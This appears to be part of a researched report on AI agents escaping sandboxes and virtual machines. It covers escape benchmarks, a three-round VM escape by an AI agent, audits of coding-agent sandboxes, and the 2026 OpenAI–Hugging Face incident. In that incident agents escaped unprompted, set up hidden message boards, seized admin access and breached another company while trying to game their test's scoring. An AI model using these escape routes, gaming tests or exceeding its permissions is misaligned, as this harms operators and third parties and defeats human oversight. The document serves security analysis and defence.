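A newer test used stronger models. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) is a sponsored article by a researcher at the security company Escape, which put four Claude models in eleven containers. Nine containers were misconfigured, and the other two were hardened, one with runc and the other with gVisor, which adds a layer between the container and the host's kernel. The models received the same instructions for every container and were not told whether it had a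 weakness.

Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 all escaped from the first eight misconfigured containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. The cheaper Haiku escaped from five of the first eight. No model escaped from either hardened container.

This result agrees with SandboxEscapeBench's findings on misconfigurations. Even Haiku escaped from each of the five easiest containers on its first attempt, in under four minutes and for less than 30 cents. Haiku's tokens cost a fifth as much as Opus 5's, but its total bill was more than twice Sonnet 5's because it kept using tokens on containers it couldn't escape from. The stronger models stopped after trying 7 to 22 approaches on such containers.

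The success of the hardened containers is encouraging but limited evidence. Escape ran only 63 attempts, so each hardened container was tested only a handful of times, and each attempt had a budget of $2. In SandboxEscapeBench, larger budgets helped considerably on harder tasks. The article mentions a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for about nine years until the technology company Tencent found it with the help of an AI system. A determined search for such a flaw would probably cost far more than $2.

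*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. The vendor Edera reports no escapes in its *Container Escape Benchmark*, which applied Marchand and colleagues' scenarios to Edera's own product.

AgentEscapeBench's *Sandbox Families* describes a more demanding benchmark, which tests whether models can break out of sandboxes set up as operators are supposed to run them. The hardest targets include Docker with default settings, a hardened Docker container, gVisor, Firecracker and the virtual-machine program QEMU, all without a deliberate weakness. A model develops its attack in one virtual machine, and the scoring software runs the finished attack in a fresh copy. Deliberately weakened versions of most targets serve as controls to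 check that the scoring software recognises an escape.

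## Tests of virtual machines against AI agents

Because all containers on a machine share its kernel, security advisers usually recommend giving an agent its own kernel. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose advice SandboxEscapeBench cites, considers a hypervisor the minimum. NVIDIA tells developers to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's with a microVM or a full virtual machine. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* also recommends full virtualisation.

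The NCSC published further interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had approved. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the advice ranks computing arrangements on a scale from an agent that runs alongside other workloads with no isolation to an agent on dedicated hardware. A second scale covers network access, which a virtual machine does not restrict by itself. Heaton (2026) lists the second scale's four levels in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* as unrestricted internet access, a list of approved destinations, access only to the AI model's own service, and no external access at all.

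The NCSC also warned that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, and recommended several layers of isolation. Six days later, a security researcher published a test in which an agent found and exploited weaknesses in a virtual machine.

### What a virtual machine shares with its host

On Linux, KVM and QEMU commonly share the hypervisor's work. KVM is part of the host's kernel and uses the processor's virtualisation features to run the guest. QEMU is an ordinary program on the host that simulates the guest's disks, display, network card and other devices.

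MITRE's *MID 015*, an entry in a catalogue of security measures, explains that operating-system kernels typically have a larger attack surface than hypervisors. An agent that takes over the guest's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor.

*Dirty Frag* describes a small test of this difference, using a kernel flaw of the same name. Like Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe, the flaw lets a program overwrite the kernel's in-memory copy of a file. All the containers on a machine share those copies, but a virtual machine's kernel keeps its own. The author ran a public exploit in a Docker container and in a microVM, and the microVM contained it.

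An agent that controls its guest can still attack the simulated devices, the programs that carry the guest's network traffic, and KVM itself. Dinaburg points out that a virtual machine has to share some things with its host to be useful. The operator needs to see the screen, move files in and out, and usually give the agent some network access. Each of these features adds code that the guest can reach.

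The location of a flaw affects how much an attacker gains from it. According to *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*, most published escapes exploit the simulated devices and give the attacker at most QEMU's privileges on the host. An operator can limit those privileges, so the attacker may need a second flaw to take over the machine. A flaw in KVM can give the attacker direct control of the host's kernel.

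Researchers disclosed at least two such KVM flaws in 2026. ITScape was in the code that handles interrupts on Arm processors, where KVM could keep using memory after releasing it. The error was in Linux from April 2024 until developers fixed it on June 5, 2026. Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) affected both AMD and Intel processors. Linux Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* describes it as the first guest-to-host attack to do so. An attacker could use it to crash the host and every customer's virtual machine on it. On distributions that let any user run KVM, such as Red Hat Enterprise Linux, an ordinary user of the host could also use it to become root.

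### What people have paid for an escape

Hypervisor escapes were well known before 2026, but they were rarer than container escapes. In 2015 a researcher disclosed VENOM, a memory error in QEMU's simulated floppy disk drive, which hardly any virtual machine still needed. In March 2025 Broadcom fixed three flaws in its VMware hypervisors that attackers were already exploiting. Two months later, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, a researcher won $150,000 for the contest's first successful attack on ESXi, VMware's hypervisor for servers.

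Google runs a reward programme for KVM called kvmCTF, in which researchers try their attacks on machines that Google provides. Januscape's discoverer says a successful entry was based on it, and Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports a reward of $250,000.

These prices are evidence that finding an unknown flaw in a well-maintained hypervisor takes rare skill and a lot of time. They are a rough measure, because companies also base rewards on how much an attack could cost them. They also apply only while the flaw is secret, because after disclosure an attacker only has to write a working exploit.

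### Three rounds against one machine

Dinaburg works at the security company Trail of Bits, which had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. The target was the kind of virtual machine that Dinaburg would normally use as a sandbox. It ran under QEMU and KVM on a development computer with Debian 12, an older Linux release that still receives security updates. Dinaburg told the agent that it was in a hacking contest and had to break out of the virtual machine and read a file on the host. The agent could do anything inside the virtual machine.

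After each round, Dinaburg updated the software that the agent had attacked and let it try again.

| Round | Software on the host | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As Dinaburg normally ran it | Januscape, public for a few weeks | The host froze |
| 2 | Latest updates for Debian 12 | Two flaws in libslirp, a networking library, both already fixed by its developers | Escape |
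| 3 | The same, with QEMU and libslirp rebuilt from the newest source code | Three unknown flaws and one KVM flaw already fixed by its developers | Escape |

The first round tested patch delay. The agent found that the host's kernel was vulnerable to Januscape and wrote its own exploit, because none was public. About an hour after the start, the exploit froze the whole computer. The agent did not get out, and SandboxEscapeBench would have scored the crash as a failure. Dinaburg counts it as one of three escapes and has no doubt that the agent would have succeeded with more work, which is plausible.

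Even so, the round undermines many operators' practice of first fixing the flaws that have public exploits. That practice would have helped against the agents that attacked OpenAI's own machine in July 2026, which used a public exploit, but it would not have helped Dinaburg, because the agent needed only the disclosure.

For the second round, Dinaburg installed the newest kernel that Debian 12 offered. The agent turned to two flaws in libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines network access. One was listed as CVE-2026-9539, but Debian 12 still shipped a vulnerable version of the library. Libslirp's developers had fixed the other as an ordinary bug, without a CVE number, so distributors and vulnerability scanners would have had little reason to notice it.

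An operator who had installed every available update would therefore still have been exposed to both flaws. Debian 12 relies on copying security fixes into old versions of programs, which works only if somebody recognises which fixes matter for security. Many smaller projects have no equivalent of the kernel's CVE team to identify those fixes. An agent can read a project's public change history and judge which of the fixed bugs an attacker could use.

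Dinaburg, a professional security researcher, admits, "I did not even know what libslirp was". Containment depended on this library, but the operator had not chosen it and could hardly have tracked its bugs. This is some of the clearest evidence in the test that complexity causes leaks.

In the third round Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU with only the features the machine needed, and the agent worked for about 12 hours. It first tried to exploit a known, unpatched flaw in a printing service on the host, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what individual programs can do, stopped it. It then tried to read the host's memory through weaknesses in the processor, but the results were too unreliable to use. Eventually it searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and related libraries for new flaws and found enough to escape. Dinaburg had reported the QEMU flaw, and it was still unpatched when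 the account appeared on August 26.

No update could have removed the three unknown flaws, since nobody responsible for the software knew of them. SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* identifies the fourth as a KVM flaw whose fix had not reached the distribution's kernel. According to Dinaburg, this was because nobody had recognised the flaw as a security problem. In the third round, QEMU and libslirp were therefore fully up to date, but the kernel was only as current as Debian 12 allowed. The test doesn't show whether the agent could have escaped if the host had also had the newest kernel.

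### How much weight the test can bear

Several features of the test made escape easier than it would be in normal use. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, because Dinaburg expected that failed escape attempts would crash the guest. An agent running on the host may be able to look up the host's software versions and settings, which an agent confined to the guest would have to work out. Dinaburg recognised that this arrangement made cheating possible and reasoned that a person could check the finished exploit for it.

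Dinaburg also restarted the computer whenever the agent froze it. On a company's server, somebody would probably step in before an agent had crashed the machine often enough to perfect an exploit. An agent would have a better chance on an unattended laptop or in a system that restarts failed machines automatically.

The host ran with its protections against processor flaws turned off, a setting that some people choose for speed. This probably made little difference to the outcome, because the agent tried to exploit the setting and gave up, and the attack that finally worked used four software flaws.

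Other test conditions made the agent's task harder than it would be in a typical deployment. Few operators build QEMU from the latest source code, and fewer leave out the features they don't use. The agent also received little help during its 12 hours.

One tester ran the agent on one computer, with different software in each round, so each result is in effect a single attempt. If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 2.5% to 100%. The test shows that a model available in August 2026 could escape from an updated virtual machine of a common type. It gives almost no information about how often such an attempt would succeed, and none about how often an agent would try without being told to.

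Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes Dinaburg's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface to contain a model with strong hacking skills, and that even a display adds to it. Schneier introduces the quotation with "It won't work", which is too sweeping a verdict on virtual machines. In the third round, the agent needed four flaws and half a day to escape a machine built around general-purpose software, while a kernel exploit that defeats a container often needs only one flaw that is already public. The extra difficulty is useful to an operator whose agent might stumble on an easy way out or follow malicious instructions on a web page, but it is not enough for an operator who expects a skilled and persistent attack.

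If the attack needed all four flaws, fixing any one of them would have broken it. But the agent could then have looked for a replacement, as it did after its attempts with the printing service and the processor flaws failed. The defender's chance of success therefore depends on how many usable combinations of flaws the software contains, which nobody knows. Removing features should reduce that number, but in the third round, removing some from QEMU was not enough.

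### Escapes with more help from people

Other published escapes from 2026 are weaker evidence about what agents can do alone. In April the security company Calif published an attack on virtual machines that run on a Mac, which came from a project where experts work with AI models to find flaws. The attack targeted QEMU and UTM, a popular program that makes QEMU easier to use on Apple devices (Ryan A., 2026, *QEMU and UTM Escape*). The result supports Dinaburg's finding that QEMU contains flaws that AI models can help to uncover, but it is a poor measure of the models' own ability because experts took part.

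In a case from July, researchers at Accomplish AI tested Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a commercial agent that ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. They gave it access to one folder and typed a single prompt. According to *Researchers Walk an AI Agent Out of Its Sandbox* (2026), the agent then read and wrote files elsewhere on the Mac without triggering a permission prompt. It could have reached login keys and cloud credentials there.

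SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* attributes the escape to CVE-2026-46331, a Linux kernel flaw that gives a user higher privileges, but the flaw can explain only part of it. The flaw was in the guest's kernel, and a Mac doesn't run Linux, so exploiting it would have given the agent control of only the virtual machine. The researchers combined it with four gaps in the product's design, and those gaps must have let the agent get from the guest to the Mac. Accomplish AI's advice to restrict the agent's access to folders suggests that file sharing was involved.

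If so, the hypervisor may have worked as its developers intended. The escape would then be more like a misconfiguration or the misuse of a permitted channel than a flaw in the boundary, and a better hypervisor would not have prevented it. The word "zero-day" is also misleading for anyone deciding how to respond, because the kernel's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, more than a month before the reports appeared. Anthropic has since made Claude Cowork run in the cloud by default, but SC Media UK reports that people who run it on their own computers are still exposed.

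The case also provides little evidence about the agent's skill, because the researchers had worked out the attack beforehand. But it is closer to what most users face. Dinaburg's agent was told to escape and spent half a day on it, whereas an attacker who already has a working method only needs to get an agent to read one prompt.

### Cloud hypervisors and dedicated hardware

The large cloud providers run their customers' machines differently from how Dinaburg ran this one. Some use microVMs such as Firecracker, which leave out most of the simulated devices. The providers also employ teams to install urgent fixes and watch for crashes. None of the published tests tested an agent against such a system, so Dinaburg's result can't be generalized to it.

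The two kinds of system share some code, because Firecracker also relies on KVM. Removing devices does not protect against a flaw in KVM itself, which is why Ars Technica describes Januscape as a threat to cloud platforms. Google's reward suggests that the company took the danger seriously, and the programme worked as intended, finding the flaw before any known attacker did. Whether similar flaws remain is unknown.

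The August test may also be out of date, because a newer model might do in an hour what took GPT-5.6-Cyber half a day. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which describes the progress of frontier models as "unrelenting". Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but their fixes could take as long to reach users as libslirp's did.

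The upper levels of the NCSC's scales avoid some of this uncertainty. If an agent has a computer to itself and escapes from the virtual machine, it reaches an otherwise empty host. For especially risky work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust choice. This is practical for a test of hacking skills but awkward for a coding agent that has to install libraries and upload its results.

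The NCSC also wants operators to be able to stop an agent at once by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. Many agents depend on a model that runs in another company's data centre, so they can't keep working after an escape if the operator cuts that connection. The switch has to be somewhere the agent can't reach from the host. Any program the agent has already started on the host will keep running. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026 for organisations that test the hacking abilities of AI models, recommends testing such shutdown procedures before they are needed.

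## Audits of the sandboxes used with coding agents

Security researchers who examined other coding products in 2026 found many more design gaps like those in Claude Cowork. Most occurred where one program acts on a file, request or approval from another.

### Files that other programs run

The largest set of findings came from Pillar Security, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) introduced seven write-ups on four products. Cursor and Google's Antigravity are code editors with built-in agents, while OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI run in a terminal.

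The sandboxes in these products generally let an agent change files in the project folder, which it must do to be useful, and protect the rest of the computer. But other programs use the same folder. When a developer opens a project, the editor reads settings files that describe how to build and test the code, and some of those settings name commands to run. The typical escape follows this route:

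agent (inside the sandbox) → settings file in the project folder → editor (outside the sandbox) → command with the developer's own access

Suppose the agent fixing the online store's checkout page follows instructions hidden in a bug report and adds a command to the project's settings file. The sandbox allows the change because the file is in the project folder. The editor later runs the command, which can reach the developer's login keys. The agent has stayed inside the sandbox, and the editor has acted as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

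The table combines Pillar's list with the vendors' replies. Miner (2026) describes the replies in more detail in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*.

| Product | What the agent could change or contact | What acted on it outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Settings that name commands to run at certain moments | Cursor's own command runner | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
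| Cursor | Version-control data in an unprotected place | Cursor's extension for Git, the version-control program | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's copy of the Python interpreter | Cursor's Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Codex CLI | Git's settings, through a command that needed no approval | Git | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor's list of automatic tasks | The editor's task runner | Google rated it difficult to exploit; Pillar lists no fix |
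| Antigravity | A macOS service that starts programs | macOS | The same |
| Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Docker | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called the report informational; the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation |

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors issued patches, but Miner's account supports that claim for only two, Cursor's maker and OpenAI.

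Google downgraded the Antigravity reports because an attacker would have to trick the user, or the user would have to trust a project that contained hidden instructions. This reasoning has some merit, since a developer who trusts a hostile project may well run its code with or without an agent. But the instructions can also enter a project that the developer wrote. Miner notes that an attacker could hide them in a copied set-up guide or a project note, and developers routinely give agents such text.

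OpenAI's response to the Docker report is defensible if the user gave the agent access to Docker on purpose, because the connection would then be a permitted channel. Docker's service can start a container with access to the user's files, so anyone who can send it requests effectively has that access too. A user who expected the sandbox to protect the home directory would still have been wrong, and few users are likely to know what the service can do.

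### Why a stronger boundary would not have helped

In the findings that involve settings files, the kernel enforced its rules correctly, so a kernel with no flaws would have allowed the same changes. A virtual machine would not have helped either if it shared the project folder with the host and the developer then opened that folder in an editor on the host.

The Docker finding and the macOS finding are partial exceptions. Moving the agent into a virtual machine would probably have blocked both routes, because an agent there can't normally contact the Mac's own services. But this protection would have come from removing a connection, and a virtual machine that passed Docker requests to the host would have had the same problem.

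Cohen and colleagues recommend running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent, and asking for approval when an agent changes a file that can start a program. Both are sensible, but the second requires someone to know which files can start a program. One of the Cursor flaws came from a settings file that was designed for another product, Claude Code, but that Cursor also accepted. Miner points out that as tools adopt each other's conventions, the list of such files grows and nobody is responsible for all of it. A developer can add to the list by installing an editor extension, without changing the sandbox. This is strong evidence that complexity causes leaks, because the danger depends on which programs share a folder, and a review of any one program could miss it.

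Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything except a list of forbidden actions, so its designers had to think of every dangerous service in the operating system. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended the opposite in 1975, that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it.

### The network filter in Vercel Sandbox

Vercel, a web-hosting company, sells a sandbox that puts each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. Vercel (2026) treats only the microVM as the security boundary and assumes hostile code controls everything inside it. A firewall on the host, where the agent can't alter it, compares outgoing connections with the customer's list of approved destinations.

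In October 2026 the security start-up AIR reported a way around that list. According to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), the flaw involves the digital certificates that computers use to prove their identity. An agent could send a specially made certificate to an approved server. While checking it, the server would contact a machine the attacker controlled and pass on the agent's data. The firewall would detect only a connection to an approved destination.

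AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it was unclear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR knew of no attacks that had used the flaw but couldn't rule them out.

The microVM had no part in this failure, so a better hypervisor would not have prevented it. Under Lampson's rule, the agent should be able to call only programs that are confined or trusted. An approved server is usually neither, since the customer approved it for a purpose such as downloading libraries and doesn't control which other machines it contacts. GitLab (2026) makes a similar point about servers that an agent can take over, as OpenAI's agents did with a package proxy in July 2026. In AIR's demonstration, the agent didn't need to take over the server.

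The flaw affects customers who limit a sandbox to a list of approved destinations, which is the most practical setting for a coding agent that has to install libraries. By default, Vercel gives sandboxes unrestricted internet access, so an agent can already send data anywhere without a special certificate. Customers can also block all outgoing traffic, which should stop the leak because the agent can't reach the approved server.

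Researchers found a related problem in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for agents. A setting described as "no network access" still let code look up internet names, which an attacker could use to send data out and receive commands, The Hacker News (2026) reports. AWS's documentation now describes the setting as limited access, according to VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*. New customers can see the limitation there, but the route remains open, so anyone who relies on the setting for complete isolation is still exposed.

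In Claude Code, the network filter and the operating system could interpret the same server name differently. VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* explains that the filter could approve a name that appeared to belong to a permitted site, while the operating system connected to a different one. The CRI-O flaw of 2022 also arose because two programs interpreted the same input differently.

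Vercel's product also had a flaw that a sounder kernel would have prevented. From August 18 to September 1, 2026, Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to researchers who could break out of its sandbox. One researcher found PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a missing check in the Linux kernel's network code. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that code in a microVM could read the host's memory about 32 bytes at a time. The researcher demonstrated this on Vercel's live service but took full control of a host only on private test machines. Vercel says no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's data.

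The researcher found no configuration mistake by Vercel, so PwnEscape is a clear boundary flaw, and operators can fix it by installing a kernel patch. AIR's finding has no general fix, because the approved servers belong to other people.

### Approvals that outlast what they approved

Docker Sandboxes, the microVM product for coding agents, keeps a developer's real keys on the host and adds them to outgoing requests. Developers can install kits, which are packages of tools and settings that other people make for an agent. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which destinations the kit could use with the developer's keys, but it failed to check on later runs whether the kit's destinations had changed.

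A malicious update could therefore redirect requests to an attacker's server, and Docker would include the key. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, and that the security logs did not show that Docker had added a key. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on November 30, 2026. A virtual machine could not have prevented this, because the program that sent the key ran on the host and was working as Docker had designed it to.

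AIR reported a similar problem with plugins, which add features to an agent. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, an attacker could replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini, even if the user had specified an exact version. Several of the runc flaws also involved something that changed between being checked and being used. That gap lasted a fraction of a second, but an approval for a kit or plugin can last for months.

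A sandbox can also fail because the agent is able to disable it. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) describes agent software in which text from an attacker could lead the agent to turn off its file restrictions without asking the user. The developers have fixed the flaw.

### How far to trust the audits

One working demonstration proves that a flaw exists in a particular product version, and the patches from Cursor and OpenAI confirm several of Pillar's findings. Audits also show how vendors respond, including where they disagree about what the sandbox was supposed to protect. Audits are much weaker evidence of how common such flaws are. Cursor appears in four of Pillar's seven findings, but it may have received more attention than the other products.

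The auditors also sell security products for agents. Most of Pillar's findings illustrate the danger that a program outside the sandbox will run something an agent wrote, and Pillar's product records when this happens. AIR sells scanners for agents and their add-ons. This does not make the findings false, but it probably affects which flaws the companies look for and how alarming they make them sound. For example, Cohen and colleagues predict "thousands more" such problems without giving any basis for the number.

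Researchers seldom report failed attacks, but hacking contests announce them. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) records that a contestant could not get an attack on Codex to work in the time allowed. Vercel also disclosed that its chief technology officer had used an AI model without safeguards to attack the company's sandbox, and that the model did not escape. Both results are mildly reassuring, but the contestant might have succeeded with a little more time, and a stronger model might have escaped Vercel's sandbox.

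The CVE catalogue is a poor substitute for a systematic count of flaws. Slides from a talk at Black Hat (2026), a security conference, list flaws that let an attacker get extra commands past a coding agent's checks. The researchers had reported 21 flaws in 11 of the products, and only five of them had CVE numbers.

### How many developers use a sandbox?

None of this applies to developers who run agents without a sandbox. Of the 68 agent users Prasakis surveyed, 26 (38%) were using a sandbox, seven had stopped and 35 had never used one.

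The true figure could be lower or higher. A third of the respondents worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis thinks that use among developers in general is probably much lower. But seven of the 35 who had never used a separate sandbox said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient, and counting them as sandbox users raises the share to 49%. Even a random sample of 68 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

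Prasakis mainly blames inconvenience. Of the 33 current and former users, eight complained of having to set up their tools and logins from scratch, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Six of the seven people who had stopped said the security benefit was not worth the effort.

Inconvenience is a less convincing explanation for the 35 people who never started using a sandbox. They could give more than one reason, and 21 had never considered a sandbox, 11 knew of no good options, and only four had looked into one and found it too difficult. Turning sandboxes on by default would probably help this group more than making them easier to install.

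The complaints about files and networking concern the same connections that the auditors attacked. Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, to address these complaints. It shares the current project folder with the virtual machine in both directions and automatically makes network services inside the sandbox available on the Mac. Prasakis accepts the risks that the agent may damage the shared files or offer the Mac a malicious service. Pillar's findings add the risk that an editor on the Mac will run something the agent wrote. A developer could avoid this by giving the agent a separate copy of the project and reviewing every change before bringing it back, but that would make file sharing slower again.

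## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a sandbox without anyone asking them to and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and looking for ways to cheat on it. By contrast, the security companies that audited coding agents arranged each escape themselves.

Both companies and outside investigators have published detailed accounts. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 and a timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for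 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### One proxy for every agent

OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, with a shell, Python and a way to install software packages. It controlled the network separately. Most containers could not reach the internet, so they fetched packages through JFrog's Artifactory, a package proxy that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory had internet access because it had to download the packages. Some runs could also view web pages through a second service called WebCache.

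Many runs used the same Artifactory login. Wijk and colleagues add that Artifactory does not separate its users' activity, so an agent in one container could see traces of what agents in other containers had downloaded.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited in the required way. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

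### From a stray file to the open internet

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. OpenAI's timeline also includes a file that an agent wrote there on April 20, so the probing may have started earlier.

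On May 12 another agent needed a missing database file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. The shared login allowed them to write files, so they didn't need to exploit any flaw.

By May 26, agents had made Artifactory send requests to outside servers for them. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run created a repository on Hugging Face using WebCache and login tokens that people had accidentally exposed online. Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why either mattered.

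On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens and used it to become administrators. They created their own accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

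The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI investigated the outage and found the unauthorised accounts and add-ons. It rebuilt the server, stopped giving new runs the shared login, blocked the functions that the agents had exploited and reported the flaw to JFrog. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The company resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

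The rebuilt server had come online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. An agent reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later, at 00:06 on July 8. The agents were now using a different flaw, which was also previously unknown. They restored the message board later that day by writing messages in the names of folders instead of in files.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Once online, the agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. On July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

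Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that users upload. On July 11 an agent uploaded a dataset that made a processing server, or worker, reveal credentials. Later that day agents exploited another flaw to run commands on a worker. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one worker to having administrative access across several clusters, the groups of machines that Kubernetes manages. By July 13 they had run code on 41 production workers and copied four private code repositories.

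Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, most of them in a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

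The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to find out how the scoring worked, although OpenAI describes the agents as searching for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting the message board. The agents had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained each flag.

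OpenAI's version of the scoring software did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. This makes sandboxes harder to design, because designers usually decide what to protect by asking what an attacker would gain. The agents attacked another company because of a false belief about their own test, and OpenAI could hardly have predicted that belief from the tasks it had set.

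### Hugging Face's shared credential

Hugging Face's permissions let the compromise of a few workers grow into a much larger breach. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* explains that the agents obtained tokens for a storage component with permission to create pods anywhere in its cluster. *KubeFence* had warned in 2025 that this permission lets its holder create a pod with weak isolation. The agents created such a pod and gained control of the machine it ran on.

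They could then read the cluster's stored secrets, which included the credential for a connector, an internal service that gives access to Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face used this credential for several clusters, and its administrator group had unrestricted rights. trackr.live quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agent held "cluster-admin on two clusters within one second". OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged pod in another. By either account, dividing the machines into clusters gave little protection against anyone with this credential.

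If each cluster had used its own credential, limited to the rights the connector needed, the agents would have had to find another way into each additional cluster. They could still have entered through the dataset flaws and stolen whatever the first workers held, and they tested so many routes that they might have found a way into other clusters too. But each extra step would have given Hugging Face more time to respond.

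The attack took place mostly over a weekend. The security company Anzenna reports that Hugging Face's detection system correctly connected the warning signs but did not page anyone. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the agents went undetected for about three days and that Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

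### How OpenAI found out

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether it had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

The agents had meanwhile returned to OpenAI's systems. On July 13, they exploited a flaw in how Artifactory handles packages for the Ruby programming language and stole the key that Artifactory used to sign login tokens. On July 19, agents running a different research model found that key, and code for using it, in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone in the environment could read. They made themselves administrators again and took control of an OpenAI Kubernetes cluster. They also created public entry points that may have exposed part of the research network to the internet.

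On the same day, agents used the Linux flaw CVE-2026-53362 to escape a container running Artifactory. At 12:03 UTC, an alert reported unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts, and at 17:37 OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages.

The responders also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face on July 20, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on July 21.

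### What held and what failed

The table sorts the layers by the three ways out: boundary flaws, misconfigurations and permitted channels. The sorting relies partly on judgement, because OpenAI does not always give the cause of a failure.

| Layer | What happened | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| Agents' containers | Two agents became root on the virtual machine around their container | Boundary flaw or misconfiguration; OpenAI gives no cause |
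| Virtual machine | No reported escape through the hypervisor | Held |
| Outbound network controls | Blocked a direct connection, but not requests sent through Artifactory | Permitted channel |
| Artifactory's storage | Agents used it as a message board | Permitted channel |
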